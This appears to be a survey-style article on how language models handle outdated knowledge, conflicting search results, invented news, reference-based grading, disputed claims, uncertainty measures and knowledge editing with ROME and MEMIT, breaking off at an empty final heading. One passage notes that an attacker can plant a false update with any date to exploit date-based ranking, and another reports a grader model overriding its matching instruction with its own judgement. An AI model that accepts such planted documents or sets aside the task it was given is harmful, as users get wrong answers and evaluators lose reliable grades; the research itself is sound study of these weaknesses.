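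A Qwen model lost 37% of its right answers and a Llama model lost 30% when the document had a neutral label and the prompt included no instruction to follow it. These samples were small, at 51 and 53 questions. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge, the losses rose to 75% and 66%. The higher figures partly measure obedience to that instruction, so the lower ones better indicate how readily the models believe a document.

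Knowing the current answer gives a model limited protection against outdated documents. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had right after it was shown a single outdated document. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, partly because they also accept much that isn't a real update.

The researchers then tested whether dates help. For 50 of the reversals, they showed four models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, with one date before the advice changed and one after. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases, or in all 50 when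 the prompt gave the information in a table.

The large models can compare two dates once they have the information that the document has expired. Without it, following the document isn't always a mistake, because a model with no information about a reversal can't distinguish an old guideline that still applies from one that doesn't. A guideline from 2019 would exist whether or not the advice changed in 2024, so it is almost no evidence on the question "Has the advice changed?" (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A model that has already learned the new advice should therefore barely change its answer because of the older document.

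Filtering documents by date before the model sees them partly solves the problem. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by relevance and age, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Such ranking could even help someone who plants a false update, since they can put any date on it.

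### Telling real news from invented news

A good test of judgement needs both true and false claims about events after the model's cutoff, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, to rate how believable claims were from 1 to 7. The 40 true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims about the same events. The true claims averaged 4.03 and the false ones 3.25, a gap of only 0.77 points before rounding. The gap was 0.28 points when the false claims were limited to those for which the model reported no reliable factual basis. The model was told to answer as a series of simulated American adults, so its ratings may differ without that instruction.

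The researchers then gave the model a briefing on common misinformation tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. The briefing included a reminder that a claim can use these tactics and still be true. With the briefing, the model rated true claims higher and false claims lower, which widened the gap between them to 2.06 points.

Without the reminder, the information about tactics made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at telling true claims from false ones when it knew nothing about them. The gap between its average ratings of true and false claims shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because its rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96 points. A warning about misinformation can therefore make a model reject more real news without protecting it from false news, which is roughly how ChatGPT and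 Perplexity's chatbot went wrong about Maduro.

The briefing gives the model no information about the events, so any improvement must come from how the claims are written. Judging claims by their style worked partly because GPT-4o wrote all the false ones, probably with recognizable habits. False updates written in the plain style of a news agency would be harder to detect.

### Graders that reject the answer key

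Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grader sees the question and a reference answer, and only has to check whether the answer being graded matches the reference. But if the reference contains an update that the grader never learned, its memory may interfere with this check. On a benchmark of current facts, it could then mark a correct, updated answer as wrong.

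Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen models as graders by replacing the reference answers with false ones. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random replacement might be Joyce John II, a name from another question in the same collection, and a plausible one might be Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The models then graded some answers that matched the false reference and some that matched the original. Because the task was to grade against the reference, a good grader should accept "Joyce John II" when that is the reference answer.

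The table shows results for six of the models on FreshQA, a set of questions, many about changing facts. The first three numeric columns show how often the grader's verdict was right. The last two show how often the grader accepted an answer that matched the swapped reference.

| Grader | Original reference | Random swap | Plausible swap | Accepted match, random swap | Accepted match, plausible swap |
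|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 89.6% | 34.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 92.6% | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 97.4% | 57.2% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 97.2% | 50.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 93.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 100% |

GPT-4o scored 64.3%, and its mistakes were one-sided. It rejected nearly two thirds of the answers that matched a randomly swapped reference, but it was right 94% of the time when the answer and the swapped reference differed. GPT-5 hardly had this problem, and its score fell only from 97.6% to 95.1%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did much better than the ordinary version. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

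Plausible swaps did less harm, probably because they conflict less with what the model learned in training. Lehmann conflicts only with the fact of who the answer is, while Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, also conflicts with the kind of person the question asks for. Lehmann therefore starts with much better prior odds in the odds calculation. Swapping in very famous people also caused more errors than swapping in obscure ones, perhaps because a model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man.

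Most real updates look more like the plausible swaps, since one politician usually succeeds another. The original FreshQA references test such updates more directly, because they date from August 2025, almost two years after GPT-4o's stated cutoff. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the reference on 200 of the 452 questions, yet it rejected only about 15 of the answers that matched the references and accepted the other 96.7%. Even if all 15 rejections were among those 200 questions, it still accepted more than 90% of the answers that disagreed with its own. Some of those disagreements may be about wording or about facts that GPT-4o had barely learned. Still, it seems to reject mainly answers that seem absurd given what it learned in training, so very surprising updates are the most likely to be rejected.

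Lee and colleagues also compared questions by how quickly their answers change. The graders lost the least accuracy on fast-changing facts and more on stable ones. This is roughly right, because a new answer to "Who is the prime minister?" deserves more trust than a new answer to a question about settled science. The researchers attribute the pattern to models having weaker memories of facts that change often. The models may also have learned that such answers tend to change. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and they predict different results for a fact such as a long-serving governor's name, which a model remembers strongly even though it can change at any election.

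Models also grade stubbornly when ordinary passages contradict their memory. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the humans was 0.79, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. In one case, a passage said that people can treat toothache at home with remedies that included sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the answer being graded agreed but repeated the remedies. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, which is a sensible concern, but it was supposed to check only whether the answers matched.

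Better instructions help only in part. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy under random swaps on FreshQA from 32.8 to 21.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step cut the loss under plausible swaps from 8.4 to 2.1 points but raised the loss under random swaps to 35.0. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In one, the reference and the answer both gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the correct answer was Shere Khan and marked the answer wrong, even though it matched the reference.

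## How should a model judge a claim that is disputed or still unfolding?

A reference answer only works for grading if the question has one right answer, and many questions don't. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's largest airport by area, but Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. Suppose half the people who ask which airport is "biggest" mean area and half mean passengers. A model that knows both facts would then give the claim "King Fahd is the biggest airport" a probability of

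$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

That number makes the model look ignorant about airports, although it would be certain of the answer if it knew what the user meant by "biggest". It would do better to name both airports and say in what sense each is the biggest.

### Four kinds of unsettled claim

The airport question depends on a definition, and other questions depend on place. A single probability averages over the possible meanings, so a model should either ask which meaning the user intends or answer each separately.

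Qualified sources can also disagree about a precise question. Physicists still dispute what causes high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) found that support for the competing explanations differs between families of materials and has shifted over time. A model could reasonably estimate the chance that one explanation will be accepted, but the user also needs to know who holds which view.

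The answer also depends on whose disagreement counts. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017) compared polls of US adults and US scientists. The two groups were about equally divided over fracking, but evolution and climate change were highly contentious only among the public.

Other claims rest on provisional figures. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), the US government revises each GDP figure 10.3 times on average, each payroll figure 12.9 times and each unemployment figure 1.9 times. The correct answer to "How fast did the economy grow that quarter?" can therefore change with every revision, even after the quarter is over. A useful reply gives the figure, its release date and how much revisions usually change such figures.

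Models can mix up the first and revised releases of a statistic. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model without a search tool, for past GDP growth. They requested the first published figures in one test and the fully revised ones in another, then worked out which weighted average of the two actual series best matched the answers. The first release still had a weight of 41% when they asked for revised figures, and only 66% when they asked for the first release. The model partly followed the request, but a blend of two releases can be a number the government never published.

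Finally, reporters may still be establishing what happened. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories from the same day. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems' scores were 11–13% lower. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source.

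This study counted an answer as correct if it matched what the BBC had reported that day. One question was how many detainees a named spokesman said had been moved from Syria to Iraq. The answer stays correct even if the total later rises, because the question specifies a speaker and a date. The scores therefore measure how well chatbots find the latest report, but not whether they can tell which reports will prove accurate.

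A model can word its own claims in the same way. After an earthquake, the statement "officials had counted forty dead by 9 a.m." stays true whatever the final toll is. It can still mislead someone who takes forty as the final figure, so the model should add that early counts often rise.

Early news also reaches a model through users who have misremembered it. When Suzgun and colleagues added false details to the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. Giving a model a longer series of reports doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that small DeepSeek R1 models forecast no better with the full sequence of news updates than with the latest one alone. The models seemed to give old and new reports similar weight.

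### What a spread of answers means

A model's uncertainty about its answer doesn't show which of these situations it is in. If a model gives three answers a probability of one third each, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If only one answer is right and the model is guessing, it has a 33% chance of being correct. If all three are valid, it can't go wrong. The entropy is 1.10 in both cases, and methods that use agreement as confidence would give each answer the same low score of one third.

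Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer, one accepted any of several, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They checked how well 16 measures of uncertainty ranked five models' answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one answer and 0.429 on those with several. The score for stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262.

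When a question lacked a detail, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. For example, a model asked "Who won the championship in 2024?" might always name the same football team, but that consistency would not show that the user meant football. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore proposes measuring ambiguity from the possible meanings of the question rather than from how much the answers vary.

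*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of correct answers more systematically. The researchers wrote 12,000 questions about subjects such as awards, political offices and rivers, split equally among questions with one, two, four and six correct answers. A typical question asked for one person who won a certain award between two years, so widening the range of years added correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge needed. They tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from four families. The table shows average results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percent.

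| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from token probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement among the model's samples was close to its accuracy on questions with one valid answer, but 26 points below accuracy on questions with six. Having more valid answers made the model right more often but also made its samples agree less. Between one and six answers, confidence based on agreement fell 15.4 points for this model but only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model knows more of the valid answers. Stated confidence barely changed and was far too high throughout.

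To fix this, the researchers add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. If a model splits its probability between two valid headache drugs, the sum stays high. On a mix of all four question types, this method had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On questions with one answer, it did about as well as the best existing methods.

The improvement is small. The method can't separate the two cases in the entropy example, since three guesses at one third each also add up to 1. It would also fail on a disputed yes-or-no question, where "yes" and "no" together account for nearly all the probability whatever the evidence is. It works when a model that doesn't know the answer spreads its probability over so many answers that the sampled ones add up to a low total.

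### When search results disagree

Search results can reveal a disagreement that the model's own sampled answers don't. Cattan and colleagues tested whether models understand why sources disagree by asking them to name the type of conflict among about nine search results per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the five models, matching the human annotators' label 65.3% of the time. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

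They then asked models to answer the questions, and another model judged whether each answer suited the type of conflict. Without extra help, between 59.4% and 68.3% of the answers did. Telling the models the true type raised this by about 24 percentage points on average, while having them predict the type first raised it by 9. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash shows where the difficulty lies:

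| Why the sources differ | Suitable answers, no help | With predicted type | With true type |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Their answers are compatible | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Some are outdated or false | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The model had the most trouble with real disputes, where it often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. It could describe a dispute adequately when told one existed. On questions with a single current answer, it tended to make the opposite mistake and hedge. Asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources said more than 260, which made an old count look like one side of a disagreement. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and said that the other figures were older.

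A newer model does only somewhat better at naming the type. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* reports 70.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the same questions, compared with 61.3% for a rerun of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the publication dates hardly affected how often it recognized outdated information (69.1% of cases with dates, 67.3% without). It probably relies on phrases such as "former" and "as of", which could make it miss an old page that makes its claim in the present tense.

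The same study rated 87.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's unaided answers as suitable, compared with 65.7% in the original work. Since both studies used the same model to write the answers, most of the difference probably comes from a more lenient judge. With that judge, giving the model predicted types raised the share to 91.6%, and giving it true types raised it to 95.3%. Predicted types showed no benefit under a second judge, so only the benefit of true types is well established.

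The order of the sources can also bias a summary. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each source contributed to a model's answer. When sources discussed different people or things with the same name, the first source accounted for 69% of the small Llama 3.1 model's answer, although there were usually about three sources. When GPT-OSS-20B summarized opposing views, the sources supported 92.5% of its claims, but it still used those sources unevenly. A summary can therefore misrepresent a dispute even if each sentence is accurate.

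### Reporting the dispute or giving a verdict

The main argument for reporting a dispute is that a verdict hides evidence the user may need. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that, when asked whether everyone should get vaccinated, answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had found listed exceptions such as severe allergies. The researchers also gave three models 100 contentious questions with conflicting sources. About half the claims in the answers had at least one source for them and one against. Prompting the models for balance lowered this share by at most two percentage points, and one such prompt raised it for Qwen3.

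But this measure gives a careless web page the same weight as a medical guideline, so a model could improve its score by hedging whenever any page contradicts a claim. In the vaccination example, a model can answer "Yes for most people, but not for those with certain allergies" without presenting a debate. That answer fits all the sources and tells the user what to do.

A model has the strongest reason to give a verdict when the evidence favours one side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or a consensus for one of them. It warns that just including a false position can sway readers toward it, even when a fact-check accompanies it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells models to present differing views neutrally and not take sides "unless the evidence clearly favors one".

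How clear the evidence must be depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the evidence has settled the question in favour of one side, $L$ the loss from giving that verdict when it hasn't, and $h$ the loss from calling a settled question disputed. A verdict is better when

$$(1-p)L < p\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+h}.$$

With $L = 10$ and $h = 2$, the model should give a verdict when it is more than about 83% confident. If a wrong verdict could seriously harm someone with diabetes, so that $L$ is 100, the threshold rises to 98%.

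A claim that experts disagree can also become outdated. If a dispute has a 10% chance of being settled each year, the chance that it is settled within two years of the cutoff is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. That is a good reason to search, but it isn't enough for a verdict, and the model wouldn't know which side had won.

Search results can make a settled dispute look open. Suppose a model finds ten pages about a question. Eight were written before it was settled and split four to four, while the two written afterwards both support the winning side. Counting pages gives six to four, but only the two later pages could reflect the settlement.

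Two recent pages could also be only the latest contributions to a continuing argument. Better evidence that the argument has ended would be former opponents changing their minds, an official body withdrawing its old advice, or independent experts confirming a proof.

Experiments on false balance have mostly tested questions where the models had learned the consensus in training. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models didn't start presenting settled science as a debate when users expressed doubt, although some held firm only by accident and did so inconsistently across turns and subjects. If a question was settled after the cutoff, the same firmness could make a model keep saying that experts are divided.

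## What does editing a fact into a model do to its judgement?

A developer who finds an outdated answer could correct it with knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it states a chosen new fact, without full retraining. The model then no longer has to find a document containing the fact and accept it. Ideally, the edited model would name Josh Shapiro as Pennsylvania's governor instead of Tom Wolf and otherwise stay the same.

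But the weights that produce the governor's name also help produce other answers, so an edit can affect the model's answers on other subjects, its confidence and which documents it follows.

### How an edit works

The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". Each of a language model's many layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both methods change the MLPs.

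In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the layers that matter for a fact. They ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they recorded all the internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so the model usually could no longer give the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single state from the first run. If that made "Seattle" likely again, the restored state must help the model recall the fact.

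Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Restoring one middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs contributed much more to this effect than attention did, so the researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

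ROME then treats one matrix $W$ in such an MLP as a lookup table. The input is a vector $k$, called a key, that represents the subject, and the output $Wk$ carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the subject's key $k_*$ over 50 short random introductions. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

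$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. With the new matrix, the key $k_*$ gives exactly the output $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*) \times \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for most unrelated keys. If it is 0.3 for another landmark, the edit changes that landmark's output 30% as much as it changes the Space Needle's. One shift of this size may not change any answers, but the shifts from a thousand edits can add up.

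A successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where this kind of tracing locates facts and where editing works.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to edit thousands at once. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and $R$ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, the change to a layer's matrix is

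$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ represents the facts already in the layer. A larger $C_0$ protects them better but makes the edit less likely to succeed. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits six layers in order. The first closes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. Researchers still use MEMIT as the representative method of its kind, for example in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

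### The usual tests

Researchers usually check whether the edited model gives the new answer (success), gives it when they reword the question (paraphrase), and keeps its answers about other subjects the same (locality). Meng and colleagues used CounterFact, a set of false facts, so that the model couldn't already know the new answers. The table shows scores for GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

| | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
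|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, all facts together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

MEMIT inserted nearly all the facts, but its locality score fell by about 10 points. The locality questions concern similar subjects, which are the most likely to have similar keys.

These scores only compare two answers. An edit counts as a success if the new answer is more likely than the original one, even if their probabilities are 2% and 1% and the model would say something else. They therefore don't show whether the model's confidence is reasonable, or whether its other knowledge fits the new fact.

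### Related facts that don't follow

If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" changes too. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such questions, which require a model to combine two to four facts. One part uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, mostly in who held a position.

After ROME edited these changes into GPT-J one at a time, the model recalled every edited fact. But it answered 0.3% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 34.3% before editing, when the old answers still counted as correct. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 11.3%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. MEND, a method that trains a second network to work out the weight changes, reached 38.2% with step-by-step reasoning. For 97.7% of the questions, the ROME-edited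 model could recall every individual fact it needed, so missing knowledge can't explain its low score.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of consequences. If an edit gives a person a new sibling, for example, the model should also list that person as the sibling's sibling, but its answer about who the person's mother is should stay the same. The researchers kept only edits that had worked and related facts that the model had known beforehand. Even so, average accuracy on the related facts was 38% to 66%.

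Editing was particularly unreliable for well-known subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right when the edited subjects were chosen more or less at random, but only 5.5% when they were popular. This is a problem for keeping a model current, because many facts people ask about, such as who leads a country, concern popular subjects.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing it into the weights. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it beat the editing method ROME by 29 points on average. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each method and found that LLaMA declined to answer in 71% of them when the fact was in the prompt and 45% when it was in the weights. ROME's failures were more often wrong or irrelevant answers.

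Editing a fact into a model may not even change the reverse of that fact. Meng and colleagues note that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT need separate edits for "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". A model can therefore give the new answer when asked one way and the outdated answer when asked the other way. If it uses the outdated answer to check the new one, it may reject a correct update.

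More recent work still finds edits that look successful but aren't. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "surface compliance". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the success of editing as illusory.

### Success under realistic conditions

An edited model often gets even the edited fact wrong when it answers normally. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that the models had originally got wrong. Success was about 96% under the usual tests, but averaged only 38.5% when an edited Llama 2 model answered normally. ROME, MEMIT and a form of fine-tuning reached 55% to 61%, while two methods that store edits in added modules reached 1% and 22%.

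Part of the gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct previous tokens at every step. If the model gets the first word of a name wrong, the test replaces it with the right one before the model predicts the second. In ordinary use, an early mistake stays in the text and can make the rest of the answer wrong.

The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics but kept repeating the name. For Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, letting the output run until the model ended it lowered success from 95.4% to 47.8% on bare questions and from 78.3% to 55.6% on prompts with task instructions.

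A developer who wants to keep a model current must also add new edits as the world changes. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, average success across methods and models was 9.3%. The average was about 3% without fine-tuning, the best of the six methods. Fine-tuning kept 40.5% of the edits but scored only about 9% on unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits together, but its success was still below 30%, and a developer can't include future changes in the batch. An earlier study, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), also found that locality, which measures how well edits leave unrelated facts unchanged, fell steadily as MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time.

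### Too little confidence in edited facts

A successful edit can still leave the model with the wrong level of confidence. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities with accuracy in ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for six of them on reworded prompts after editing with ROME. The last two columns give average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative number means underconfidence.

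| Model | Accuracy after editing | Average confidence after editing | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 42.5% | −3.2 | −10.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 40.3% | 43.3% | +10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.0% | 54.7% | −12.3 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 64.2% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.3% | 51.6% | −3.1 | −15.7 |
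| Mistral 7B | 37.9% | 35.8% | −1.5 | −2.1 |

Confidence fell relative to accuracy in all six models, though only slightly in Mistral and Llama 3 8B. The versions trained on human feedback tended to start out more confident, so editing sometimes improved their calibration. The before-and-after comparison is rough, because the unedited models were right on at most 25% of these prompts and the researchers scored them against different answers than the edited models.

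Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the shift toward underconfidence comes from the goal of editing. An edit succeeds once the new answer is more likely than any other, so editing doesn't raise its probability further to match its accuracy. Changing the weights can't be the whole explanation, because stating the new fact in the prompt also made most of the models underconfident. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise found that edits to the weights consistently increased models' uncertainty, and that the usual tests of single edits missed this.

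Underconfidence can defeat the purpose of an update. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above 60%. If an edited model gives its new answers about 55% confidence, the system will withhold many of them, even if 69% are right. It will still give an outdated, unedited answer if its confidence in that answer is 80%, and Elbadry and colleagues found that many outdated answers have high confidence.

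### What a thousand edits do to other facts

Editing can also have side effects on how a model chooses between its memory and a document. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on facts about other subjects. The main test used 174 questions that the unedited model had answered correctly and confidently with three different prompt templates.

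Anand wrote four passages for each question. One agreed with the model's remembered answer. The other three all gave the same competing answer, but presented it as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or as a false claim backed by unsupported authority. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the score is the log-odds between the two answers:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(\text{competing answer} \mid q,c) - \log P(\text{remembered answer} \mid q,c).$$

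If the model gives the competing answer a probability of 60% and the remembered answer 3%, the score is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. With the probabilities swapped, it is −3.0. For a conflicting passage, a positive score means that the model favours the passage over its remembered answer. The further the score is from zero in either direction, the more confident the model is in its preference.

A model's judgement can get seriously worse without the average score showing it. In this invented example, the model should accept the two updates and reject the two false claims.

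| Passage | Before editing | Every score halved | After a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine update 1 | +10 | +5 | +2 |
| Genuine update 2 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| False claim 1 | −10 | −5 | +3 |
| False claim 2 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Errors in the two most confident choices | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average is zero in every column, although the harmful edit makes the model's two most confident choices wrong. The smaller spread means that the scores now differ less from one passage to another. In a pilot test with real edits, the standard deviation dropped from 12.08 to 5.56, but the average fell by only 2.70 because some scores rose and others fell.

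But a smaller spread can be harmless. Halving every score, for example, leaves the model's choices and their order by confidence unchanged. Anand therefore also sorted the choices by how far their scores were from zero and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which grows when more of the errors fall among the model's most confident choices.

### Separating editing from ordinary damage

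Any change to a model's weights could make it worse in general, so Anand ran several controls. Retesting the unedited model gave the same results as before. Anand also added random noise of the same overall size as the edits to the same layers, and increased the noise in five steps to see how much harm general damage would do.

The edits came from MEMIT, a related method called AlphaEdit, and two versions of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

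| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread, compared with before | Rise in area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

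Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, but the area rose about 20 times as much as it did with random noise. The error rate on the most confident quarter of choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Expected calibration error in the accompanying capability tests barely moved, from 0.296 to 0.299, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the problem either.

Gentle LoRA made the model more inclined to keep its remembered answers, while MEMIT made it more inclined to follow documents. Both methods increased the area by about 0.10, so a general shift toward memory or toward documents can't fully explain the loss.

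Gentle LoRA almost tripled perplexity, so it did more general damage than its MMLU score suggests. The heaviest random noise raised perplexity to a similar level, 25.97, and increased the area by 0.088, which is 82% of the rise under gentle LoRA. But it also lowered MMLU to 0.3725. MEMIT is cleaner evidence of a specific effect, because it harmed the model's judgement more than the heaviest noise did while changing MMLU and perplexity much less.

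It's also unclear how much of the LoRA result comes from learning new facts and how much from fine-tuning in general. As another control, Anand repeated the aggressive LoRA edits with the answers shuffled among the facts. After 100 edits, this shrank the spread about as much as the real edits did, so Anand treats that result as a side effect of fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled answers damaged the model too much for a useful comparison. Anand reports no shuffled version of gentle LoRA. (Ordinary further training can also change a model's confidence.)

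The effect of MEMIT was distributed across the five layers it edited. Applying the change to any one layer produced almost none of the effect, and removing it from any one layer undid only about half. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by repairing a single layer.

### Searching with an edited model

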